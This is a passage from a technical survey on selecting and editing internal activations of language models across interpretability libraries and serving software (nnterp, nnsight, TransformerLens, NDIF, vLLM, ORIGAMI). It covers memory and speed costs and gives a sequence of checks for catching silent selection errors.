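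If nnterp doesn't recognize a model's module names, the user can supply them in a `RenameConfig`, for example with `attn_name="custom_attention"`. Accessing attention probabilities takes more work. nnterp's *Adding Support for Your Model* describes how to use nnsight's `.source` to find the operation that produces them, then write a small class that points to it. For GPT-J, that operation is a dropout call inside a function that the attention module calls.

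Dumas's paper gives different counts of the architectures nnterp covers, with 16 families in the abstract, 21 in the evaluation section, and 26 model classes in the appendix. The counts probably differ because "family" has no fixed meaning. Four of the 26 classes are for Gemma models, for example, and grouping the classes by brand name gives about 17 families. The list of classes is the best guide to whether nnterp supports a particular model.

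The shared names also don't cover the components inside the attention block. As of version 1.3.0, access to queries, keys and values is still on nnterp's wish list. To read a head's query, a researcher has to use each model's own modules, such as `c_attn` in GPT-2 and `q_proj` in Llama.

### Component addresses in MURANO

Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, describe a toolkit built on nnterp that gives components written addresses. The query of L5H3 at the last token has the address

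```
L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1
```

The parts of a MURANO address are the layer, the module, the head, the projection (Q, K, V or O) and the token position. Some operations accept only certain addresses. Only path patching uses the projection, and only to specify a query, key or value that receives the change. MURANO can therefore test what influences L5H3's query, but its recording step cannot select the query itself.

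Makou and colleagues used path patching to repeat part of the IOI study by Wang and colleagues, which had found four heads that act on the Name Movers' queries. Patching through these heads into the queries of Name Movers 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the model's preference for the right name by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. Patching into the queries of the third Name Mover, 9.6, raised the preference by 4.9%.

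An address works on another model only if its module name also works there. MURANO standardizes the names `residual`, `mlp_out` and `attn_out`, and nnterp provides `self_attn` and `mlp`. MURANO keeps any other path as the user wrote it, so an address that contains GPT-2's `c_fc` would fail on Llama. Layer numbers don't always carry over either. For example, one experiment changed activations in layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, but GPT-2 small has no layer after 11.

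An address that is valid in two models may refer to unrelated components, because nothing in training ensures that head 3 of layer 5 has the same function in both. Repeating the search that found the head usually makes more sense than reusing its address. In MURANO, one step can select components and pass their addresses to a later step that patches or removes them, so each model gets its own list.

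The team's main IOI experiment is a search of this kind. It patches every head in turn, reading the numbers of layers and heads from the model. On GPT-2 small, the three heads with the strongest negative effects were the three Name Movers. The code uses the attention mask to find each prompt's last real token because `p-1` could be padding. Makou and colleagues did not test how many models their toolkit works on.

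### Run files in CircuitKIT

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, describe a toolkit whose run files don't need to mention locations at all. A file for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small could begin like this:

```
model: gpt2
task: ioi
discovery:
  algorithm: eap-ig
  level: neuron
  sparsity: 0.3
```

The algorithm, EAP-IG, is Hanna and colleagues' form of attribution patching, which uses averaged gradients. CircuitKIT scores every component and drops the lowest-scoring 30%, a proportion that makes sense for a model of any size. It saves the scores, model, task, algorithm, level and settings in a record called `CircuitScores`. To repeat the search on another model, the user changes the first line.

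Seth and colleagues ran two tasks, IOI and greater-than, on six models from different families, including GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2. They changed only the model's name in the file from one model to the next, and all twelve runs finished. They scored each resulting circuit on a scale where 1 means the full model's behaviour and 0 means its behaviour on corrupted prompts. When the components outside the circuit carried corrupted values, every circuit scored at least 0.91. When those components were set to zero, so that the circuit worked in isolation, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

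The record has to include the algorithm because different algorithms find different components. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the 15 highest-scoring components from EAP-IG included 9 of 15 heads from the published circuit. Another algorithm, CD-T, found none of those heads, though its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two tests.

The setting `level: neuron` also needs care, because its meaning depends on other settings. By default, a "neuron" in an MLP is one of the numbers the MLP reads from or writes to the residual stream, so an MLP in GPT-2 small has 768. With `mlp_hook` set to `post_act`, it is one of the 3,072 hidden units that most researchers call neurons. For attention, the paper describes a neuron as one entry in a head's own dimension, which would give 64 neurons per head in Llama-3.2-1B. But the paper's total of 1,179,648 units for that model requires 2,048 per head, the width of the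 head's output after $W_O$.

Switching models can also change which prompts are used. By default, CircuitKIT drops a pair of prompts from a custom dataset if the clean and corrupted versions have different numbers of tokens. On one dataset with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it kept 265 of 334 pairs. It might keep a different set for a model with a different tokenizer, so part of any difference between the models' circuits could come from the prompts.

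CircuitKIT can find circuits in any model that TransformerLens 2.18 can load, but it can edit fewer models. Pruning a head means changing the original weight matrices, whose names and layouts differ between model families, so the toolkit needs a table of weights for each family. Seth and colleagues used the tables for Llama, Qwen and Gemma in their experiments, and the toolkit also has tables for Mistral, Phi, GPT-2 and Falcon.

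### Parts without a counterpart

Shared names work best when models have the same parts in the same order. In GPT-2, the layer 5 MLP reads the output of L5H3. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the layer 5 MLP gets no input from the heads in its own layer. Both models have `blocks.5.attn` and `blocks.5.mlp`, but only GPT-2 has an edge between them.

The language model OPT has no MLP module. Its blocks contain the two linear layers directly, so nnterp's configuration class has an `ignore_mlp` option for such models. A query for `mlps_output[5]` then has nothing to select, so the researcher has to use the output of the second linear layer.

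What a name refers to can also depend on where the model applies layer norm. In GPT-2, layer norm comes before attention, and `blocks.5.hook_attn_in` in compatibility mode gives the residual stream before layer norm. OLMo 2 applies layer norm after attention. According to TransformerLens, the same name in OLMo 2 gives the residual stream after attention, so a patch there would come too late to change attention's input.

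DeepSeek's recent models compress keys and values into a smaller shared vector. TransformerLens doesn't offer its separate query, key and value input names for these models, because the compressed vector doesn't split cleanly into keys and values.

Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention, and its hook points have names such as `in_proj` and `conv1d`. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can compute a matrix of how much each token contributes to later ones, which can be compared with attention. Its rows don't necessarily sum to one, so code that treats them as probabilities would give misleading results. Some hybrid models, such as Falcon-H1, run attention and a state-space model side by side in every block. Each block then has an attention part, but patching it doesn't change the information that the state-space model in the same block carries between tokens.

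In MoE models, the name `mlp` covers the router and all the experts. Each layer of Mixtral has eight experts and uses two per token, so "neuron 1,000 in layer 5" could mean any of eight neurons, and six of them don't run for a given token. `mlps_output[5]` is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. If it differs between two prompts, the router may have picked different experts, or the same experts may have produced different results. The router's scores would help to tell these cases apart, but nnterp doesn't yet have an accessor for them.

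Such designs are common in new open models. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists several from the autumn of 2026, including Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1, an MoE model with four sliding-window attention layers for every global one. Heads in a sliding-window layer can attend only to recent tokens. A script that measures how much each head attends to the first token would run on every layer, but on a long prompt the heads in four-fifths of the layers would score zero because that token is outside their window.

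## Selecting from large and deployed models

Weights stay in memory with the model, but PyTorch normally frees an activation's memory after the last step that uses it. A researcher therefore has to choose which activations to keep before the run or store all of them, and storing all of them quickly takes up a lot of space.

### The memory cost of storing everything

For a text of $n$ tokens, each attention head has a table of $n^2$ attention probabilities, called its attention pattern. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a 32-bit number takes four bytes. At 1,024 tokens, the patterns of all the heads take

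$$144 \times 1{,}024^2 \times 4 \approx 604 \text{ million bytes},$$

or 604 MB. The residual stream after every layer takes much less:

$$12 \times 1{,}024 \times 768 \times 4 \approx 38 \text{ million bytes}$$

The difference depends on the length of the text. If the number of tokens quadruples, attention patterns take 16 times as much memory, while the residual stream takes only four times as much.

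| Tokens | All attention patterns | Residual stream after every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.4 MB | 2.4 MB |
| 256 | 38 MB | 9.4 MB |
| 1,024 | 604 MB | 38 MB |

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and it accepts much longer texts. Storing its attention patterns for a 16,384-token text as 16-bit numbers would take about 550 GB, nearly seven times the memory of an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU).

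The pattern of L5H3 alone takes 4.2 MB at 1,024 tokens. But a slice such as `pattern[:, 3]` shares memory with the full tensor, so saving it keeps all twelve heads of the layer, about 50 MB, in memory. Saving `pattern[:, 3].clone()` keeps only that head.

### Running a request alongside the model

In nnsight, the researcher writes the request as code inside a `with model.trace(...)` block before the run. nnsight extracts this code and runs it in a separate thread while the model computes. When the code reads a module's `.output`, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The code then has the real tensor and can change it before the model continues. After the block, only values marked with `.save()` are still available.

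The version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe first recorded the request as a small, separate graph, then connected that graph to the model's graph wherever the request read or replaced a value.

Because the request runs alongside the model, it has to ask for values in the order in which the model computes them. nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices* calls this a critical rule. It is easy to break by accident, as in this request:

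```
with model.trace(prompt):
    resid = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
    q = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output[:, :, 192:256].save()
```

The second line fails because a block's output is the last thing the block computes, so `c_attn` has already run by the time the first line has its value. Swapping the two lines fixes the error. The wrong order looks natural because `h[5]` comes before `attn` in the path.

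Sometimes swapping is inconvenient, for example when two helper functions each read several layers. The researcher can then put the second request in an `invoke` block without a prompt:

```
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(prompt):
        resid = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()
    with tracer.invoke():
        q = model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output[:, :, 192:256].save()
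```

Each `invoke` block has its own thread, so the order rule applies to each one separately. According to an unofficial copy of NNsight's guide, a block without a prompt can access the whole batch, but it must come after at least one block with a prompt.

The rule applies to activations, not weights. In a logit lens, for example, the code can call `model.lm_head` on the output of block 6 before the forward pass reaches that module.

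Some requests break the order in a way that no rearrangement can fix. Suppose a researcher wants to replace L5H3's query with numbers from the output of block 8. That output depends on the query, so the combined graph would contain a cycle, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' rules exclude. The experiment needs two runs:

```
with model.trace(prompt):
    late = model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1, :64].save()

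with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[5].attn.c_attn.output[:, -1, 192:256] = late
```

### Sending the request to a shared model

A request written in advance can also run on someone else's computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models loaded and runs researchers' nnsight requests on them. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Access is free for research.

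After setting an API key, the user adds `remote=True`. This reads the query of head 3 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token:

```
model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    q = model.model.layers[5].self_attn.q_proj.output[:, -1, 384:512].save()
```

Only saved values are sent back to the user, so narrow selections reduce download time as well as memory use. The slice above is 256 bytes in 16-bit numbers. The residual stream after every layer for a 1,024-token prompt would be about 268 MB and would take four to five seconds to download at 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

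One test compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. Petals sends the residual stream to the user, who changes it and sends it back. The two services were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it makes the change on the server and can return just the difference between two logits.

They also compared NDIF with running models on their own cluster, using 32 IOI prompts and models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF had already loaded the models. Communication added a roughly constant delay to each NDIF request. Overall, NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

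Sharing one copy of a model restricts what users can select. As Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe it, NDIF blocks direct access to the weights and allows only approved operations, so that one user's experiment can't affect another's. Users can still imitate many weight changes by changing activations. For example, setting L5H3's mixture of values to zero has the same effect as setting its rows of $W_O$ to zero.

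NDIF offers only open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that companies could run such a service for their closed models without revealing the weights.

### What serving software changes

Companies that offer a model to many users run it with serving software such as vLLM, which is much faster than Hugging Face's Transformers. Some also read activations in deployed models. Google, for instance, uses probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to detect misuse of Gemini. Several optimizations that make serving fast change where a value is or whether a hook can reach it.

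vLLM processes tokens from many requests in a single pass and joins them into one long table with no separate dimension for prompts. Suppose GPT-2 small receives a new ten-token prompt, A, while it is generating text for two other users, B and C:

```
row       0 to 9      10           11
request   A           B            C
tokens    the prompt  newest one   newest one
```

The residual stream is now a 12 × 768 tensor. The index `[:, -1]`, which normally selects the last token of each prompt, here selects the last of the 768 entries for every token. To find the last token of A, a program needs the boundaries between requests (0, 10, 11 and 12), which vLLM stores with each batch. The tensor's layout can change in the next pass. vLLM may also split a long prompt over several passes, or skip the beginning of a prompt if it still has the keys and values from an earlier request that began the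 same way. The skipped tokens have no new activations to select.

Models too large for one GPU need to be split. In tensor parallelism, each processor holds part of every weight matrix. In AWS Neuron's *Tensor Parallelism (TP)*, for example, each of eight processor cores holds an eighth of each matrix in GPT-OSS-20B, and the cores then combine their partial results. Hugging Face's *Distributed inference* notes that communication between processors takes time, so the method works best within a single machine.

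Splitting GPT-2 small across two processors would usually put heads 0 to 5 on one and heads 6 to 11 on the other. Each processor then holds 1,152 of the 2,304 columns in the fused output of `c_attn`.

| | Unsplit model | First processor | Second processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| columns 192 to 255 | query of head 3 | query of head 3 | query of head 9 |
| key of head 3 | columns 960 to 1023 | columns 576 to 639 | absent |

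Each processor's $W_O$ output contains the contributions of only six heads until the processors combine their results. After that, every processor has the same residual stream, so a program can read it from any of them but must make each change on all of them.

Serving software also merges operations. Besides using fused attention kernels, vLLM's code for Llama replaces `q_proj`, `k_proj` and `v_proj` with one layer, `qkv_proj`, so Hugging Face's names for those three layers match nothing. Each of the model's blocks returns two tensors whose sum is the residual stream, so reading only the first gives the MLP's output.

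Finally, vLLM records the model's GPU operations once as a CUDA graph and replays the graph for each batch. Replay doesn't run the model's Python code, so ordinary hooks don't run either. Using hooks requires turning CUDA graphs off, which makes the model slower.

### Building selections into the server

In *ORIGAMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) describe an extension of vLLM that includes the selections in the recording. They first surveyed 20 interpretability methods and found that four properties describe how a method uses the model: whether it reads or writes, under what condition, at which point in a layer, and in which layers.

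Developers write these properties in a short program. The paper's main example adds a vector that makes the model refuse a request, but only if the activation at layer 12 is similar enough to another vector. In simplified form:

```
write(add refusal vector)
  layers     15:23
  location   after the MLP
  condition  similarity at layer 12, after the MLP
```

The text gives the range as layers 15 to 23, but also says that the method writes to a quarter of the layers. A quarter of a 32-layer model is eight layers, which suggests that the range excludes layer 23, as a Python range would.

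Before the server starts, a compiler inserts these steps into the model's code. It rejects a program that names a location the model doesn't have, or one whose condition depends on a layer that doesn't come before the change. nnsight also requires this order, but ORIGAMI checks it before any user's request arrives. The paper's main text mentions eight locations, while its appendix lists nine. They include a layer's queries, keys and values, the heads' mixtures before $W_O$, and an MoE router's scores.

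Operators have to make their selections before the server starts, but they can turn each one on or off later. Switching takes microseconds, compared with 28 seconds to restart vLLM with Llama-3.1-8B. The server also keeps a table with one bit for each pair of request and method, so that a method can apply to only some users' requests in a batch.

Fused kernels never store attention probabilities, so ORIGAMI uses a modified kernel, FlashInspect, which keeps only those above a threshold $\tau$. At each block of keys, it calculates each key's share of the total so far. This share can only fall as more keys arrive, so the kernel can drop any key whose share is below $\tau$.

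Suppose $\tau$ is 0.25 and the exponentials of four scores are 6, 2, 8 and 4, in two blocks of two. After the first block, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the kernel keeps both keys. After the second block, the total is 20, so the kernel keeps the third key, with a share of 0.4, and drops the fourth, with a share of 0.2. The second key's share has fallen to 0.1, so a final check removes it, which leaves the first and third keys with shares of 0.3 and 0.4.

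Each token's attention probabilities add up to one, so at most $1/\tau$ entries per token can reach the threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and 16,384 tokens, each head yields at most 163,840 entries instead of 268 million. These are enough to find strong attention, but someone who needs the whole pattern still has to compute it separately. The kernel also mixes the value vectors in the same step, so a method can read the probabilities but can't change them before the mixing.

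Blum and colleagues measured the overhead against unmodified vLLM 0.11.1 with its default settings, including CUDA graphs. They sent 250 prompts at once to keep the GPUs fully occupied, discarded three warm-up runs and averaged seven more. Most tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large. The table also includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that convert an activation into a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

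| What the server does | Loss of throughput | Extra time between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| runs one of nine methods | 1.84% on average | similar trend |
| exports attention probabilities with FlashInspect | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| recomputes attention probabilities | 19.9% | 22.7% |
| runs an SAE on one layer | | 2.6% to 9.1% |
| runs SAEs on five layers | up to 29.9% | 13.5% to 42.8% |

One drawback of SAEs is that they use memory the server needs for users' keys and values. In a test with Llama-3.1-70B, five SAEs took 11.5 GB on each GPU. Turning them off and freeing their memory let the server handle about 50 requests at a time instead of 35.

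In a comparison with existing tools, adding a vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the time between tokens by 1.2% with ORIGAMI, 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens. EasySteer, a library made for this kind of change, was about as fast as ORIGAMI on simple cases, but its throughput fell by up to 39% on more complex ones. The TransformerLens result is the least reliable because it comes from a single run of a library not designed for serving.

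Blum and colleagues report that methods add no overhead while they are off, and in their test with six methods, speed returned to normal when the methods were turned off. But they also write that some methods split an operation that vLLM would otherwise fuse, and that ORIGAMI doesn't restore the fused version when the method is off. Someone also has to place the hooks by hand for each new architecture, and requests that share a cached prefix can't use different methods.

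### nnsight and other tools on vLLM

nnsight comes with a wrapper for vLLM. Each request can contain its own selection, so the researcher doesn't have to choose everything before the server starts. The post *vLLM-Lens*, from April 2026, lists the wrapper's limits at that time. It worked with only one version of vLLM, had only recently gained tensor parallelism and couldn't place different layers on different machines.

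The post presents a competing plugin, also called vLLM-Lens. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with the 30-billion-parameter OPT model and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. Their plugin was 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM wrapper in version 0.6.3 and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, though about 20% slower than vLLM alone. They ran the test on the cluster they had optimized the plugin for. A version of nnsight then in development matched the plugin's speed on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The results for 0.6.3 are therefore a poor guide to the speed of the current release, 0.8.4.

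vLLM-Lens can handle very large models. It ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs. However, it reads and changes only the residual stream, so it can't select a single head.

vLLM itself has been able to save hidden states, its name for the residual stream and similar values, since version 0.18.0. The main purpose is to train the small models used in speculative decoding. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* points out that the documented method saves them only for the prompt's tokens, so it doesn't help with generated text.

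### Speed on a researcher's own machine

Speed matters less for experiments on a single machine. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) compares Poupart's own library, also called TDHook, with four others. The benchmark takes the introductory task from each library's documentation and repeats it in TDHook. The task is an intervention for nnsight, storing activations for TransformerLens, and calculating how much each input contributed to the output for Captum and Zennit. Poupart ran more than a hundred variations with different model and batch sizes, each in a separate process, and measured time and memory on a CPU alone and with part of an A100 GPU.

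TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum at explaining several outputs at once, and needed about half as much disk space as TransformerLens. Captum used memory efficiently but slowed down with larger batches. TransformerLens needed extra memory to convert each model to its own format, and needed more for larger models.

Each library had a different task, so the results can't be used to rank the other four against one another. TDHook's version of the TransformerLens task also wasn't identical, because TransformerLens modifies the model.

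In measurements published in January 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed how long several libraries took to load a model and patch activations for 32 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts on a machine with four H100 GPUs. One of the libraries was baukit, a small set of tools by David Bau.

| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
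|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 0.073 s | 0.352 s |
| pyvene | 3.1 s | 5.7 s | 0.074 s | 0.348 s |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 s | 20.6 s | 0.205 s | 0.332 s |
| nnsight | 3.5 s | 6.0 s | 0.073 s | 0.335 s |

They conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library for its features rather than its speed. The one exception they mention is the time TransformerLens takes to load a model, but TransformerLens also took almost three times as long as the others to patch GPT-2 XL. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because nnsight has since changed how it runs requests and TransformerLens' current class no longer converts the weights by default.

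## Checking that the right component was selected

A wrong selection usually returns a tensor of ordinary-looking numbers, and the program keeps running without an error. One well-documented case began with an update to Hugging Face's Transformers library.

### When a tuple became a tensor

Before version 4.54, released in July 2025, each layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple whose first element was the residual stream. Since then, the layers have returned the tensor itself. Scripts written for the old format often read the last token's vector with `output[0][:, -1]`, where `[0]` takes the tensor out of the tuple. For one prompt of ten tokens and a model of width 768, the update has this effect:

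| Expression | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| `output` | a tuple | 1 × 10 × 768 |
| `output[0]` | 1 × 10 × 768 | 10 × 768 |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | 1 × 768, the last token's vector | 10 numbers, the last coordinate of each token |

Some scripts stop at this point because, for example, a probe with 768 weights can't take ten numbers as input. But a script that computes the cosine similarity between two ten-token prompts still returns a number between -1 and 1. Edits can mislead even more. The line `output[0][:, -1] = 0` used to erase the last token's state, which should ruin the prediction. Now it sets one of 768 coordinates to zero at every token. If the model's answer doesn't change, the researcher may conclude that the last token's state doesn't matter at that layer.

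Dumas writes that the update caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but doesn't name any. Researchers who checked the release notes could easily have missed the change, because it isn't among the six breaking changes listed in *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, a reprint of the notes. The notes do say that the developers moved the handling of optional outputs, such as attention probabilities, out of the models' `forward` methods. The tuples existed to carry such outputs, so the change probably came from this move.

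Deleting every `[0]` from a script isn't a safe fix. In GPT-2, the blocks now return tensors too, but according to nnsight's documentation the attention modules still return tuples. This version works for both:

```
h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
assert h.shape == (1, 10, 768)
last = h[:, -1]
```

### Other silent failures

If the selection is empty, editing it leaves the model's output exactly the same. Editing even an unimportant head normally shifts the logits slightly, so identical output is a warning sign. The exception is an edit at a token after the prediction's position, which can't affect that prediction.

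A filter that matches too many components is harder to spot from the result, because the extra matches can produce a large effect, which researchers often hope for. For example, the filter "blocks.1" also returns layers 10 and 11.

A value read before normalization has the same shape as one read after it, so checking the shape doesn't distinguish them. In *Last layer hidden state*, a Hugging Face forum user asks whether the last of GPT-2 small's 13 hidden states (one for the embedding and one for each layer) comes before or after the final layer norm. It comes after, unlike the other twelve, so logit lens code that applies the final layer norm to all 13 normalizes the last one twice. To check this, one can apply the unembedding directly to the last state, which gives the model's logits. The list is also easy to misread by one layer, since `hidden_states[5]` is the input of block 5 and `hidden_states[6]`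 is its output.

Addition provides a similar test inside a block. Modular's *Transformer block* explains that GPT-2 normalizes the input of each attention layer or MLP but adds its output to the original, unnormalized value. Suppose the residual stream is (7, 3), which layer norm turns into (1, -1) if its learned scale and bias have no effect, and attention outputs (2, 0). The next value in the residual stream is (9, 3). Someone who had selected the normalized value by mistake would get (3, -1), which doesn't match.

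An edit can also change a copy that the model never uses:

```
def edit(module, args, output):
    changed = output.clone()
    changed[:, 4] = 0
    # missing: return changed
```

If a forward hook edits a copy of a layer's output but returns nothing, PyTorch continues with the original output. Copying is often necessary, however. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to modify forward hook output correctly?*, gggg111 reports an error from a hook that changed a layer's output directly, which prevented PyTorch from computing gradients. A reply recommends editing a clone and returning it.

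If a script edits a tensor in place after saving the original with `output.detach()`, the edit also changes the saved copy, because the two share memory. Comparing them then shows no difference. Saving `output.detach().clone()` avoids this.

A hook from an earlier run can stay attached. Suppose a researcher switches off head 2 by mistake, then uses `add_hook` to add a hook that switches off head 3, as intended. Both hooks now run, so both heads are off. Running the same notebook cell twice can also attach the same hook twice. This is harmless if the hook sets a head to zero, but a hook that adds a vector will add it twice.

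TransformerLens' documentation calls this persistence the main danger of PyTorch hooks and recommends `run_with_hooks`, which removes its hooks when the run ends. The usual exception is computing gradients, because backward hooks have to stay attached through the backward pass. The user therefore sets `reset_hooks_end=False` and must remove the hooks afterwards. `reset_hooks()` removes all hooks except those the user marked as permanent, which also require `including_permanent=True`. To detect a leftover hook, the user can save the logits from a run without hooks at the start and repeat that run after each experiment. If the logits differ, either a hook is still attached or something has changed the weights.

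Shared weights cause a different kind of surprise. Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 reads the word "Paris" and sets that token's row in the embedding matrix to zero. The unembedding uses the same matrix, so the logit for " Paris" becomes exactly zero at every position. GPT-2's logits are usually well below zero, which means that the model would probably now predict " Paris" after almost any text. The researcher could mistake this for a discovery about how the model reads. This line shows whether the two parts share their weights:

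```
model.lm_head.weight is model.transformer.wte.weight    # True for GPT-2
```

To change only what the model reads, the researcher can edit the embedding's output at that token and leave the weights alone.

### Six checks for one head's query

The following checks find most of these errors. The cheapest come first:

1. Count the matches.
2. Check the shapes.
3. Recompute a downstream value from the selected one.
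4. Replace the value with itself and expect no change.
5. Replace it with zeros and expect changes only downstream.
6. Compare the value with a second tool's.

Suppose the selection is the query of L5H3, on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The model is Hugging Face's GPT-2 small, loaded with `attn_implementation="eager"` so that it returns attention probabilities. This code performs the first three checks:

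```
seen = []
def read(module, args, output):
    seen.append(output.detach().clone())

tokens = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
layer = model.get_submodule("transformer.h.5.attn.c_attn")
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(read)
with torch.no_grad():
    base = model(**tokens, output_attentions=True,
                 output_hidden_states=True)
handle.remove()

assert len(seen) == 1                               # check 1
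qkv = seen[0]
assert qkv.shape == (1, 10, 2304)                   # check 2
q, k = qkv[0, :, 192:256], qkv[0, :, 960:1024]

scores = q @ k.T / 8                                # check 3
future = torch.ones(10, 10).triu(1).bool()
A = scores.masked_fill(future, float("-inf")).softmax(-1)
assert torch.allclose(A, base.attentions[5][0, 3], atol=1e-4)
```

An exact name can match only one module, so the first check counts how often that module runs. A count of zero means the model never calls it, and a count of two or more means the researcher has to choose between calls. For queries that select several nodes, the check counts the selected nodes, as Penzai's `.assert_count_is` does. Hook points can also exist without ever running. TransformerLens tests for this with `benchmark_gated_hooks_fire`, in `transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration`, which checks the attention hook points that run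 only with certain settings.

Shapes are most informative when every dimension has a different length. With a twelve-token prompt, GPT-2's attention probabilities have the shape 1 × 12 × 12 × 12, so the shape doesn't show which dimension corresponds to the heads. A shape check also can't detect that the wrong head was selected, because every head's query has 64 numbers per token.

The third check can detect that the wrong head was selected. It calculates attention probabilities from the selected query and key, then compares them with the model's own probabilities for head 3. If the researcher had counted heads from one and taken columns 128 to 191, the query would belong to head 2 and the probabilities wouldn't match. The check would miss the mistake if the researcher made it everywhere, because the query, key and probabilities would all come from head 2 and would match.

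The next two checks change the value:

```
def replace(new):
    def write(module, args, output):
        output = output.clone()
        output[:, :, 192:256] = new
        return output
    handle = layer.register_forward_hook(write)
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(**tokens, output_attentions=True,
                    output_hidden_states=True)
    handle.remove()
    return out

same = replace(q)                                   # check 4
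new = q.clone()
new[4] = 0                                          # "Tower"
zero = replace(new)                                 # check 5
```

The logits in `same` should equal those in `base`, apart from possible rounding differences on a GPU. If they don't, the script reads from one place and writes to another, or it changes the tensor's layout between the two steps. The new value should come from an earlier run, as it does here, because assigning a tensor to itself wouldn't test this. An edit that never reaches the model also passes this check, so the researcher still needs the fifth check.

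Setting the query to zero at a single token gives more precise predictions than setting it to zero everywhere:

| Value | Expected result |
|---|---|
| residual stream up to the input of block 5 | unchanged |
| attention probabilities of the other 11 heads in layer 5 | unchanged |
| attention probabilities of head 3 at "Tower" | 0.2 for each of the five tokens up to "Tower" |
| output of block 5 at "Tower" | changed |
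| output of block 5 at all other tokens | unchanged |
| later blocks, tokens before "Tower" | unchanged |
| later blocks, "Tower" and the tokens after it | changed |

Each kind of mistake causes a mismatch in a different row. If the edit modified another head, that head's probabilities change instead. If it modified the head's value, the output of block 5 also changes at later tokens that attend to "Tower", and no probabilities change in layer 5. If it applied to every token, the output of block 5 changes almost everywhere. If a hook remains from an earlier experiment on layer 2, the residual stream already differs from `base` before block 5.

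The last check reads the same value in TransformerLens:

```
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")
ids = bridge.to_tokens(prompt, prepend_bos=False)
hook = "blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out"
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids, names_filter=hook)
assert torch.allclose(q, cache[hook][0, :, 3], atol=1e-4)
```

TransformerLens splits the fused layer into heads with its own code, so if its values match nnsight's, that supports the choice of columns 192 to 255. But `TransformerBridge` and nnsight both run Hugging Face's model, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in that model's code. The older `HookedTransformer` is a separate implementation, so it provides a more independent test, though TransformerLens' developers plan to remove it in the next major version. For values other than queries and keys, both tools should use the original weights, because weight folding changes many of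 the numbers.

The tolerance of 0.0001 is also the default in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_outputs module*, which compares a model's components with Hugging Face's. It suits 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so two correct tools can disagree by far more than the tolerance. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* therefore converts bfloat16 models to 32 bits before its main comparisons.

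A passed benchmark can be weak evidence. TransformerLens' function for comparing all forward hooks has a default tolerance of 0.5, which its documentation defines as the fraction of mismatches allowed, so a model could pass with wrong values at almost half of its hook points. Checking the result for the hook point you need is safer than relying on the overall pass.

### nnterp's automatic tests

nnterp runs some checks of this kind whenever it loads a model. Dumas lists four, and they noticed the change in Llama's and Qwen's layers on the day of the release. For each of them, the table gives an example of an error it would miss.

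| Test | An error that would pass |
|---|---|
| module outputs have the expected shapes | reading a value after normalization instead of before it |
| attention probabilities sum to 1 | reading head 4 instead of head 3 |
| interventions affect the output | changing more than intended |
| skipping layers preserves causality | taking the wrong slice of the right layer |

nnterp skips a layer by passing the layer's input on as its output. Dumas doesn't explain the causality test further, but it presumably checks that skipping a layer affects only what comes after that layer.

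The tests are sanity checks, as Dumas says, and can miss errors in identifying modules or attention probabilities. NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing* adds that a model may transform its attention probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them. The probabilities nnterp reads would then pass the test but differ from those the model uses to mix the values. The test can also reject correct probabilities. In GPT-OSS, a head can give part of its attention to a learned "sink" that isn't a token, so its probabilities over the tokens add up to less than one.

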